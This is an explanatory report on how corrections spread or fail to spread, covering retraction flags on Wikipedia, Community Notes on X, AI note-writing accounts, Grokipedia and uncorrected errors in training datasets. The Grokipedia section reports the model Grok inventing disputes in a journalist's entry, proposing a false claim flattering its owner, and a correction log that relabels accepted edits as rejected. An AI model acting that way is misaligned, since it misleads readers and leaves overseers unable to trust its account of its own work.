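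A person then has to decide what to do. Replacing the reference may be enough if another study supports the same claim, but if a section depends on the retracted paper, somebody has to rewrite it. An editor who wants to keep the citation, perhaps because the article describes the controversy, can mark it as intentional, which removes the red notice but leaves a plain note about the retraction.

Shi and colleagues found that after the bot flagged a citation, its hazard of repair was 2.34 times that of otherwise similar unflagged citations. The bot can flag only citations that are still there when it runs, so flagged citations have already survived for some time. Comparing total survival times would therefore make the bot look useless or even harmful. To avoid this, the researchers split each flagged citation's history at the flag and counted the earlier days as unflagged.

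The estimate is still an association. The volunteers who brought the bot back may also have put unusual effort into working through the articles it flagged, and that effort could fade. But a notice on the affected article plausibly helps, since editors would otherwise have to discover the retraction themselves.

Citations to open-access papers were also repaired faster, with a hazard ratio of 1.68 compared with papers behind a paywall. Attention on Twitter (now X) before the citation became a problem had a similar association at first, with a hazard ratio of 1.62 for each standard deviation increase in the log number of posts. This association weakened with time, and the published coefficients imply a ratio of roughly 1.3 after 1,000 days. Repair was also faster when the article had described the paper as disputed from the beginning, with a hazard ratio of 1.63.

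The number of people who had edited a page made no measurable difference to how soon it was repaired. A popular article may have hundreds of editors, but most of them are there to change something else and have no reason to check whether a journal has retracted one of the article's references. Pages in more of Wikipedia's subject categories were repaired sooner, possibly because volunteers use these categories to find articles that need maintenance.

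Editors took longer to repair references to papers with many academic citations. Each standard-deviation increase in the citation count, again on a logarithmic scale, reduced the hazard of repair by about 15%. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

Headbomb explains that Wikipedia has a separate template for papers with errata, but RetractionBot doesn't add it, so editors have to notice errata themselves.

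### When a newspaper becomes the source for Wikipedia's error

Even a prompt correction may not last if other publications have already copied the error. In circular sourcing, a newspaper or book repeats a false claim from Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor then cites that publication as evidence for the claim. This makes the claim appear to have an independent source.

In February 2009, on the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became Germany's economy minister, a prankster added "Wilhelm" to the ten first names in his Wikipedia entry. According to The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*, the newspaper Bild printed the false name above a front-page headline the next day, and the news site Spiegel Online also used it. Spiegel's writer had checked the name only on Wikipedia, although a news agency had supplied the correct version.

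Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself* recounts that a Wikipedia editor removed the extra name, "Wilhelm", and asked for proof. By then, press reports seemed to confirm the name. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) describes how somebody put it back and cited one of those reports.

The request for a source was sensible, but it made the error harder to remove. An editor could delete the name as unsupported before the newspapers copied it, but afterwards had to show that a national news outlet was wrong. Neither the page nor the newspaper article showed where the journalist had found the name, but the revision history contained a clue, since "Wilhelm" had appeared on Wikipedia before it appeared in the press.

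In this case the prankster confessed on a media blog two days after the edit, and Bild and Spiegel Online published corrections that week. Without a confession, such an error can last for years. In 2008, an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Several British newspapers repeated it, and Wikipedia's article eventually cited one of them as the source. Editors removed the name in 2014, after The New Yorker revealed the joke.

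## Do crowd-sourced notes arrive in time to matter?

On X, users can propose corrections to posts, called Community Notes. Most proposed notes never appear, and those that do typically appear about 15 hours after the post. That is much faster than Wikipedia editors deal with citations of retracted papers, which takes years, but half of a post's reposts come within its first five or six hours. A note cuts the reposts that follow it by roughly half, but cuts the post's total reposts by only about 12% to 21%.

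### How a note gets onto a post

On X, only the author can change a post, so anyone else who wants to correct it has to attach a note. The company began testing these notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), contributors need at least six months of activity on the platform, a verified phone number and a clean record.

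A contributor writes a short note, ideally with a source, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Ordinary users can't see the note at this stage, but X promises to show it once enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. A simple majority isn't enough, because a large political camp could then push through its own notes.

The company publishes the scoring program, and Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out its central equation. The program predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

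rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general level, or how readily contributors as a whole call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater term, which is high for generous raters.
- fᵤ and fₙ are viewpoint factors for the rater and the note. The program infers them from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. If both have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating.
- iₙ is the note term, the helpfulness that remains after the program has accounted for everything else.

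The program counts ratings as 1, 0.5 or 0 and searches for the values that best reproduce them. It also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for the general, rater and note terms as for the viewpoint factors. It therefore attributes a pattern of ratings to viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high iₙ only if viewpoint can't explain its support. X displays a note that marks a post as misleading if the note's iₙ reaches about 0.40.

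In an invented example that ignores the penalties, two camps of equally generous raters have viewpoint factors of +1 and −1, and μ is 0.3. Eight raters from one camp call a note helpful, and two from the other call it unhelpful. The equation fits these ratings exactly with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0.2, so the note stays hidden despite 80% approval. A second note, approved by 70% of each camp, has fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.4, which is just high enough for the note to be displayed.

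### Notes that disappear again

The program recalculates iₙ as new ratings come in. If support for the second note later fell to 50% in one camp, iₙ would drop to 0.3 and the note would disappear from the post.

Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their helpful status. Notes receive many more ratings once they become visible. Contributors whose past ratings resemble the note writer's become more supportive, while those with opposing rating histories become more negative. Notes on health, politics and posts by influential users were especially likely to lose that status.

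Some of the negative ratings are organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post that made an unfounded claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached helpful status about three hours after it was proposed. The account behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and it lost that status after about a day. Other raters may have disagreed with a note once they saw it, and some of the notes that disappear deserve to be removed.

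### What a note does to later sharing

To measure a note's effect, researchers have to estimate how far the post would have spread without it. Comparing final totals for posts with and without notes doesn't work, because popular posts are more likely to attract notes.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) collected minute-by-minute repost counts for about 237,000 posts with proposed notes. They matched posts whose notes X displayed with similar posts whose notes stayed hidden, about 41,000 posts in all, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups. Both groups followed the same trend before the notes appeared. Afterwards, reposts of the posts with displayed notes were 39% lower than expected in the first hour and 68% lower in the twelfth.

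The final version of the study, in *Nature Communications*, found that notes reduced the later spread of posts by 61.2% on average, according to the University of Giessen. It also found that notes made authors 94.3% more likely to delete their posts. In the preprint's raw data, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note and 9.8% of the others.

*Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) compared 575 posts whose notes scored just above 0.40, the threshold for public display, with 711 whose notes scored just below it. Such notes should be of similar quality, so the main difference is whether the public saw them. Displaying a note reduced later reposts by 49.1%. A separate method, which paired posts that had spread almost identically before the note, gave a reduction of 52.4%. Total reposts, including those made before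 the note appeared, fell by only 16% to 21%.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) studied 40,078 posts with proposed notes. It used synthetic controls, which combine several uncorrected posts to estimate how a corrected post would have done without its note. Once attached, notes reduced further reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, including the time before the note, the reductions were 11.6%, 13.3%, 6.9% and 5.5%. These estimates come from the preprint, and PNAS published a correction to the paper in March 2026 (*Correction for Slaughter et al*).

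None of these studies assigned notes at random, but Renault and colleagues cite an internal A/B test that X's staff ran when the programme launched in 2021. It found 25% to 34% fewer reposts. This effect is smaller and comes from a pilot in one country, but it is in the same direction.

### Why halving the later shares changes the total so little

Suppose the invented health website posts its wrong dose on X, and the post would get 1,000 reposts if nobody corrected it. A note appears after 600 of them and halves the remaining 400. The post ends up with 800 reposts, 20% fewer than it would have had. In general,

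total reduction = reduction after the note × share of the spread still to come

Renault and colleagues' two figures are consistent if most reposts happen before a note appears. If a note halves later reposts and reduces the total by 16% to 21%, then 32% to 42% of reposts were still to come when it appeared, and 58% to 68% had already happened.

Their timing data would suggest an even smaller remainder, since a typical post gets about 80% of its reposts within 16 hours. They attribute the difference to notes arriving sooner on widely seen posts, which count for more in the total.

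Dividing the repost figures from Slaughter and colleagues in the same way, 11.6% by 46.1%, implies that about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared. For views, the share is about 41%. These figures are rough, because averages over thousands of posts don't divide as neatly as the numbers for one post, but they suggest that more than half of the people who saw a corrected post saw it without the correction.

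Chuai and colleagues found a larger effect, but even a 61% cut in later spread reduces the total by only about 20% if a third of the spread is still to come when the note appears. Their estimate leaves out the first hour after display, when notes had the least effect, and covers all displayed notes, while Renault and colleagues looked at borderline ones.

Speed matters more. With half of the reposts still to come at five hours, a note that halves them would cut the total by 25%. The same note at 16 hours would cut it by 10%. Early notes also seem to work better on the people who see them. Chuai and colleagues found a 68% reduction for notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post, compared with 46% for notes that took 20 to 24 hours.

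X provides no repost history for deleted posts, so Renault and colleagues' estimate leaves out the added effect of deletions, and they regard it as a lower bound.

### How late, and how often?

Published figures for the delay range from hours to weeks. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), covers English-language posts with visible notes from March 2024 to March 2025. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) analysed all 1.76 million notes that contributors had submitted by March 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026.

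| Source | Clock starts with | Clock stops with | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | the post | a visible note | median 14.3 hours, mean 15.5 hours |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | the post | a visible note | median 15.6 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | the post | a visible note | mean 61.4 hours |
| R Street Institute | the note's creation | the first verdict, helpful or not | median about 6 hours, mean 21 to 22 hours |
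| DDIA | the note's submission | publication "in a definite way" | mean 14 days in 2025 |

DDIA's figure of two weeks and ISD's figure of 15.6 hours are both plausible because they measure different things. DDIA reports a mean, which a few very slow notes can raise well above the median. In R Street's data, such notes make the mean more than three times the median, but it is still under a day, so they probably don't explain the whole gap between DDIA's figure and ISD's. The end point probably matters more, because a note can appear, lose its status and regain it, so its definite publication may come long after users first saw it. ISD's figure is the better guide for someone reading the post, who can use the note as soon as it first appears.

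ISD's median delay covers only posts that got a visible note. Most posts with a proposed note never get a visible one, so if those posts were counted as still waiting, as the Wikipedia study counted unrepaired citations, there would be no median delay. DDIA found that over 90% of submitted notes are never published. Among English notes, the published share fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, when 17% had no ratings.

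Many of these notes were wrong or unnecessary, and several may be about the same post, so the share of posts that get a displayed note is higher than the share of notes that X displays. In the dataset behind *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, about 15% of posts (35,265 of 233,908) had a displayed note at some point.

But accurate notes also go unpublished. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections that had the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two of those. Of 50 sampled popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, five got a visible note, after a median of 46 hours. The requirement for agreement keeps out partisan notes, but also accurate ones on subjects where one camp rejects the facts.

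*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the programme reduced engagement with misleading posts. Coverage and delay together explain how this can be true even though notes reduce reposts of the posts they appear on. If 15% of flagged posts get a note, and each of those loses a fifth of its reposts, reposts of flagged posts fall by about 3% overall. The true figure may be a little higher, because posts with displayed notes tend to be more popular, but an effect of that size is easy to miss.

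### Seven months of AI note writers

In September 2025, notes by AI accounts began to appear in X's data. Developers enrol these accounts through a separate programming interface, and human contributors rate the notes like any others. R Street, a US think tank that opposes European-style regulation of platforms, identified 24 active AI accounts that had written 31,464 notes by March 2026.

The AI accounts wrote 93 notes in September and 8,109 in February. By March they were writing 12.7% of all new notes. Human contributors kept writing about as many as before, so the AI notes mostly added to the total.

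X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human notes. The AI accounts did better on every main topic, including politics. R Street attributes this to neutral wording and better sourcing. Every AI note included at least one link, often to Reuters, the BBC or a fact-checking site, so these corrections still depend on other people's reporting.

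The comparison has several limitations. R Street counted every account outside the special interface as human, but DDIA had earlier found that the most prolific English contributor was apparently a bot that flagged cryptocurrency scams. Only 3.1% of its 43,000 notes were published, and accounts like that lower the "human" average. The AI accounts also choose which posts to annotate. Helpful ratings measure what raters thought of a note, not whether it was accurate.

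The AI writers' typical fault was correcting posts that didn't need it. Raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of their unhelpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was only a joke.

Notes from AI accounts reached a verdict about as quickly as human notes, in a median of 6.0 hours compared with 6.3, and the difference could be chance. Both waits shortened over the seven months. R Street measures the wait from when an account submits a note, so its figures can't show whether AI accounts spot false posts sooner. Even if an account responded to a post within a minute, its note would still have to wait hours for the raters.

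Those raters are now the bottleneck. R Street counted 7,040 AI notes that had received too few ratings, and projects that about 6,200 of them would be displayed if enough people rated them. It suggests adding AI raters, whose ratings would count less than human ones. That could shorten the wait, but it would also change what it means for a note to be displayed. Until now, it has meant that people who usually disagree both found the note helpful. R Street had no data on reposts or views, so it is still unknown whether AI notes have reduced the spread of false posts.

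### Does the note travel with the post?

X stores posts and notes separately, so anyone who collects posts as text also needs to collect the notes. The programme's early documentation, Birdwatch's *Download Data*, describes daily public files of notes, ratings and status histories that leave out anything from the most recent 48 hours. If a note is deleted, later files keep its status history but drop its text.

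The notes file identifies each post only by a number, so a dataset builder who downloads it gets "the correct dose is 5 mg" without the post that gave 50 mg. A builder who has only the posts gets the wrong dose uncorrected. Matching notes to posts requires getting the posts from another source. Renault and colleagues paid $5,000 a month for access to X's data, and ISD used a commercial monitoring service. A public search tool for notes can take several hours to fetch the posts behind newly proposed notes, according to its *How it works* section.

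The builder would also have to check each note's status, because the file includes the notes that X never displayed. Those are over 90% of the total, and some of them are false.

A web crawler reads the page instead of these files, and there seems to be no published test of whether it captures the note along with the post. Even if it does, a crawl in the first 15 hours after the post will usually be too early for the note, and one weeks later may come after the note has lost its status. News articles and other websites that quoted the post before the note appeared contain the claim without the note. If the author deletes the post after being corrected, a later crawl of X will find neither the claim nor the note, but those quotations stay online.

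## What changes when the text was written by AI?

Errors in AI-written text are often harder to correct than other errors, though they may be no harder to spot. A journal can ask an author to explain a mistake, and a Wikipedia editor can look up who added a sentence and when, but much AI-written text has no author to ask and no official version to fix. Two encyclopedias have responded in opposite ways. Grokipedia is written by a language model, which also accepts or rejects corrections. Wikipedia's volunteers now remove some AI-written text without checking whether it is true.

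### How much of the web is AI-written?

Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third, though this figure is less certain because few web pages carry a publication date.

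*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of all web pages were AI-generated in August 2026. The study analysed 5.1 million pages in every language from crawls between 2019 and 2026, and found that the share has been growing by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

This estimate is more than twice Pew's. Both teams used the same detector, but Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for missed AI text and false alarms. One month's growth in AI text can't explain the gap. Differences in language can't explain it either, because AI text is more common on English pages, which should make Pew's figure higher.

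Missed pages probably account for part of the gap. In early 2021, before ChatGPT, Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages, which gives a rough false-alarm rate. If 24% of pages really contained AI text, a detector with that false-alarm rate would have to miss about six in ten of those pages to flag only 10% of all pages. That is a high miss rate, so the teams probably also counted different things. Pew counted pages with "significant" signs of AI authorship. Visokay and colleagues counted pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

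AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least connected of their six groups account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. Fewer readers are likely to notice an error on a small business's website, and the site is unlikely to have a corrections policy.

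More AI text doesn't necessarily mean more errors. Researchers from Stanford University, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive found no measurable rise in false statements as AI text spread across the web. Their result covers the web as a whole, so it doesn't show what happens to an error once somebody has found it.

### Nobody to ask

A journal article has authors to question, a DOI that links it to any later notice, and an official copy that anyone can check other copies against. Wikipedia's contributors are often anonymous, but *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) argues that the site's public revision histories still preserve some accountability.

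The invented drug page from the first section has none of this. The site's owner can't say where the 50 mg dose came from, because a model generated it and there may never have been a source. Nothing links the page to its five copies, and a reader who finds two versions can't tell which came first or which is right.

Many human-written pages have the same problem, and a newspaper that publishes an AI-written article is still responsible for it and can print a correction. So the publisher often matters more than the author. But generating text costs so little that sites can publish thousands of pages that nobody has read or taken responsibility for. Chatbot answers are even harder to correct because they usually have no public address, so a user who spots a mistake can't leave a correction where the next user would see it.

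### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

It can be hard to find where an error should be corrected. For example, in November 2022, a Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent papers noticed that one of them mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The usual term is scanning electron microscopy.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes a theory about the origin of "vegetative electron microscopy" from Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also investigates suspect papers. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that digitised the page may have read straight across. Magazinov suggested that an AI model then learned the phrase and reproduced it in generated text, and that other authors plagiarised that text.

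Translation is another possible explanation. In Persian, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and most of the articles Magazinov found had authors from Iran. Both explanations could be true, since a mistranslation in a few papers would give a model more examples to learn from.

When Retraction Watch searched Google Scholar, it found nearly two dozen articles with the phrase, and their publishers had reacted very differently:

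- Springer Nature retracted the paper that the chemist had noticed, in 2024, after an investigation that also found compromised peer review.
- MDPI corrected another paper, changing the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy".
- Elsevier defended a third at the time. A spokesperson explained that the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria.

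Retraction Watch knew of no other retractions. Each publisher decides only about its own papers, so MDPI's correction left the other papers unchanged. If Magazinov is right, the error arose when software misread the 1959 article, so the article itself has nothing to correct. A model that learned the phrase could also suggest it to an author who had never seen any of the faulty papers.

This error was at least easy to search for. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles every week for known signs of fraud, now looks for the phrase. A wrong dose can't be found this way, because "50 mg" is correct in thousands of other texts.

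### An encyclopedia where the AI reviews corrections

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by the language model Grok, keeps one official version of each article. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, launched it on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. It had about 885,000 articles at launch and over 6 million by August 2026.

Grokipedia readers can suggest a correction by highlighting a passage, proposing a change and citing their sources, but they can't edit the article themselves. A language model then accepts or rejects the proposal and generates an explanation (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026, *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*). In the first months, the median suggestion received a decision in roughly three minutes (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*). That is far quicker than a journal or a Community Note, though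 the three minutes don't include the time before a reader notices the error.

Grok's speed in deciding on edits is little evidence that its decisions were right. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) found that Grok accepted 70% of human suggestions and about two thirds of its own. By then, its own made up more than three quarters of all suggestions. On 31 January, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although files released the day before had mentioned him several times.

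Something that Grok made up can be especially hard to remove. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, Savage (2026), a journalist, describes finding that his Grokipedia entry included articles that didn't exist and disputes that had never happened. In one of these disputes, a National Review writer had supposedly accused him of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in an article of 30 July 2020.

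An experienced Wikipedia editor asked Grok to read Savage's blog post about the errors and correct the entry. Grok rejected the request as too vague, and objected that the only source was Savage himself. He thought that was reasonable as a general policy. But while someone can correct a wrong date by citing a source with the right one, hardly anybody publishes a source saying that an event never took place.

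On the second attempt, the editor challenged only the claim about the plea agreement and added a press release from the US Department of Justice. The agreement was dated 19 August, so nobody could have quoted it in July. This time Grok deleted the claim and accepted the same blog post as supporting evidence. Savage later got most of the other fabrications fixed or removed.

Savage was lucky that the false story contained a date he could disprove. On Wikipedia, an editor can remove a claim if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Grokipedia also cites sources, but they don't always support its claims. PolitiFact checked its citation for the death of the singer Feist's father and found a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs from 2017, when he was still alive, that didn't mention his death.

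### Five months without corrections

On 24 April 2026, Grokipedia stopped deciding on suggested edits without announcing it. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no accepted or rejected suggestions from the following three months. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. Readers had repeatedly asked Grokipedia to mention that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public in June, but its SpaceX article still didn't mention this.

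The articles seem to have stopped changing too. DiResta and Robertson found archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and the main text of every page was unchanged. They ruled out a flood of bad suggestions as the cause, because Grok had been accepting 76.5% of factual suggestions until then.

The public record of earlier corrections had also become unreliable. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted. When Grok rewrote many articles, apparently on 14 March, those passages disappeared, and the site changed the label on suggestions it had accepted to "rejected". In the log for the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes.

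Reviews resumed in the autumn. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing suggestions again, and the next day IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported a new version of the site. Wikipedia can also be slow to make corrections, but no single reviewer's absence would stop them all.

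### If Wikipedia fixes an article that Grokipedia copied

Many of Grokipedia's errors may have come from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia's articles within three days of its launch, and 56% carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. They split both sites' articles into 250-token passages, used a model to represent each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the others.

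A score of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the words are the same, but some passages were identical. Grokipedia's entry on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's typo "Commissioned on 1996" and didn't carry the notice. Hadad and colleagues found that Grokipedia was more likely to keep Wikipedia's text for popular articles and to rewrite articles with many references or recent disputes.

Suppose Wikipedia's article on the invented drug gave the dose as 50 mg when Grokipedia copied it in October 2025, and a Wikipedia editor corrected the dose in May 2026. The correction would have changed only Wikipedia. Grokipedia's copy would probably still have said 50 mg in September, because Grok would have had to revise the article or accept a suggestion to change it, and neither seems to have been happening that summer.

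The notice would not have helped readers much, because it names Wikipedia but gives no version or date. Readers can't tell whether the copy is older than the correction. Rewriting makes such errors harder to trace. Mehdizadeh and colleagues observe that recent versions of Grokipedia seem to depend less directly on Wikipedia's text. An article can still keep a wrong number after every sentence around it has changed.

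Meanwhile, the original Wikipedia articles may be improving. A study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarise, found that people edited an article more after Grokipedia published a counterpart, especially if the two differed a lot. If some of those edits are corrections, Grokipedia's copies will lack even more of Wikipedia's corrections.

Other AI systems then pass on what Grokipedia contains. In January 2026, The Guardian tested GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, and found that it drew on Grokipedia. Wikipedia's article on Grokipedia says the model cited the site frequently, while heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that material from the site appeared without credit, so ChatGPT may have named its source only some of the time. Users who see no citation don't know which page to check for a correction. An analysis cited by DiResta and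 Robertson counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems by March 2026, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia.

### Why Wikipedia removes AI text without checking it

Wikipedia's volunteers have tightened their rules on AI text in three steps. The first, in August 2025, covered articles that nobody had reviewed before posting. Editors normally discuss a deletion for seven days. According to heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, administrators may now skip this discussion if an article contains fabricated references or a phrase typical of a chatbot answering a request. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of a computer science article that cites research on beetles.

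These signs identify only careless users, who could avoid them by deleting a line or checking the references. Wikipedia's second step was therefore a general ban. At first, it prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, it extended the ban to AI text in existing articles, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a model to polish their own writing or help translate an article from another language edition of Wikipedia.

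The community had previously been divided. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, told 404 Media that the mood had shifted, with "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). Earlier that month, a suspected AI agent had written several articles and edited others. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and cause far more disruption than a person.

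A ban doesn't remove text that is already there. In July 2026, Wikipedia added a third rule, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, which lets volunteers remove a person's edits in bulk. They can do this only if the person has been blocked for using AI, has become inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or if other editors agree to the removal in a public discussion. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that are very likely to be AI-generated.

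If these conditions are met, any volunteer can undo the edits without reviewing them. An article written almost entirely by that person can be nominated for deletion, and an administrator deletes it if nobody objects within five days. Anyone can restore the text, but must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

### What the faster rule costs

The rule moves the work of checking from the person who removes a text to the person who wants to keep it. In a hypothetical case, a blocked editor has made 200 AI-written edits, 60 of which contain an error. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take a volunteer 50 hours. Undoing them all might take an hour or two, but it would remove the 140 sound edits along with the 60 faulty ones.

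The harm from removing correct text depends on whether someone replaces it. Somebody may soon rewrite a passage on a popular subject from better sources, but correct information on an obscure subject may be lost for good. Undoing an edit also restores the earlier text, so if the AI-written version had corrected a wrong dose, the wrong dose returns. There seem to be no published figures yet on how much correct text the rule has removed or how much of it volunteers have restored.

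Editors can also misjudge who used AI. Wikipedia's guideline *Writing articles with large language models* warns that some people write like a language model, and that style alone does not justify sanctions. In a forum thread, *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused and failing to get the decision overturned. This is only the editor's side of a single dispute. Presumptive removal makes such mistakes more harmful, because one judgement about a person can affect hundreds of edits.

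Still, Wikipedia has good reason to accept losing some good text. Its rules require sources that readers can check, and a generated sentence may cite a source that doesn't support it. Leaving 200 such edits online for months gives readers and crawlers time to copy the errors. Wikipedia already applies a similar rule to people who repeatedly violate copyright. Journals do much the same when they retract hundreds of papers over manipulated peer review without testing every result.

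However, presumptive removal is a poor correction for anyone who has already copied the text. They can learn from the edit summary that AI probably wrote the passage, and follow a link to the discussion about its author, but the summary doesn't include the right dose or identify which of the 200 edits were wrong.

### When a program can check the text

Some AI-written work can be checked without trusting its author. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). At 17 million lines, the proof is too long for anyone to check by hand, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean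 and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

If a step in a formal proof doesn't follow, a proof-checking program rejects the proof and shows where it fails. Anyone with a copy can run the same check, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or which copy is the official one. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove, but its statement is far shorter than the proof.

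A program can't check the drug page this way, because the page could be internally consistent whether it gave the dose as 5 mg or 50 mg. The correct dose depends on the results of clinical trials.

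## Do official corrections reach the datasets used to train models?

Most official corrections are missing from the public datasets that have been checked. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that a collection of EU law still had the wrong wording for 95.5% of the corrections that a search could test. A collection of scientific papers contained about 12,200 retracted ones, most of them not marked as retracted. These errors should be among the easiest to fix, because an official body or a journal has already corrected or withdrawn each text, and software can read the public records.

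### How the audit searched for errors

Gracia used three sets of corrections. The EU publishes corrigenda to its laws in its Official Journal. The RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards (RFCs), lists errata and marks the confirmed ones as "verified". Retraction Watch keeps a database of retractions. In all three systems, the original text usually stays available and the correction appears elsewhere.

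One of the errata concerns RFC 3390, a 2002 standard that raised the limit on the initial window, which is how much data a computer may send at the start of a connection before it has to wait for a reply. Computers may also start with less, but the original text reads "a TCP MAY start with a larger initial window" (TCP is the software that manages the connection). As printed, the sentence permits computers to exceed the limit. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a reader reported the mistake in January 2016, more than 13 years after publication, and a reviewer confirmed in April that "larger" should be "smaller".

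For EU law and the standards, a program searched the datasets for both the wrong and the corrected wording of each passage. The passage has to be long enough to be distinctive. For example, the words "a larger initial window" also appear in a later section of RFC 3390, where they are correct. For retractions, the program compared titles and publication years.

Other steps needed judgement, such as deciding whether a web page really repeated an error or how serious a correction was. Gracia had Claude, an AI model, make these decisions and used separate Claude sessions to check samples, typically 30 cases with a pass mark of 27. Six checks failed during the audit. Gracia responded by changing the method, measuring the error rate on a larger sample, or reporting the result only as individual cases. A law student reviewed the legal examples and a few model answers, but no person reviewed the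 rest. A lawyer was supposed to review the seriousness ratings, but two other AI systems did it instead.

Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measurement tool used in the audit, and so has a commercial interest in the problem. However, Gracia wrote down the methods and predictions for each step in advance and published the data, scripts and AI readings. For three steps, the public timestamp meant to prove that the methods and predictions were written in advance came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results.

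### EU law

EurlexResources is a collection of EU legal acts and part of MultiLegalPile, a larger corpus for training legal models. Gracia checked it against corrigenda that change only the French, Italian or English version of an act. These corrigenda contained 3,847 corrections to acts published by the end of 2021. The dataset included the act for 2,960 of the corrections. In 2,082 of these cases, it was possible to determine whether the dataset had the wrong or the corrected wording, and in 1,989 it had the wrong wording.

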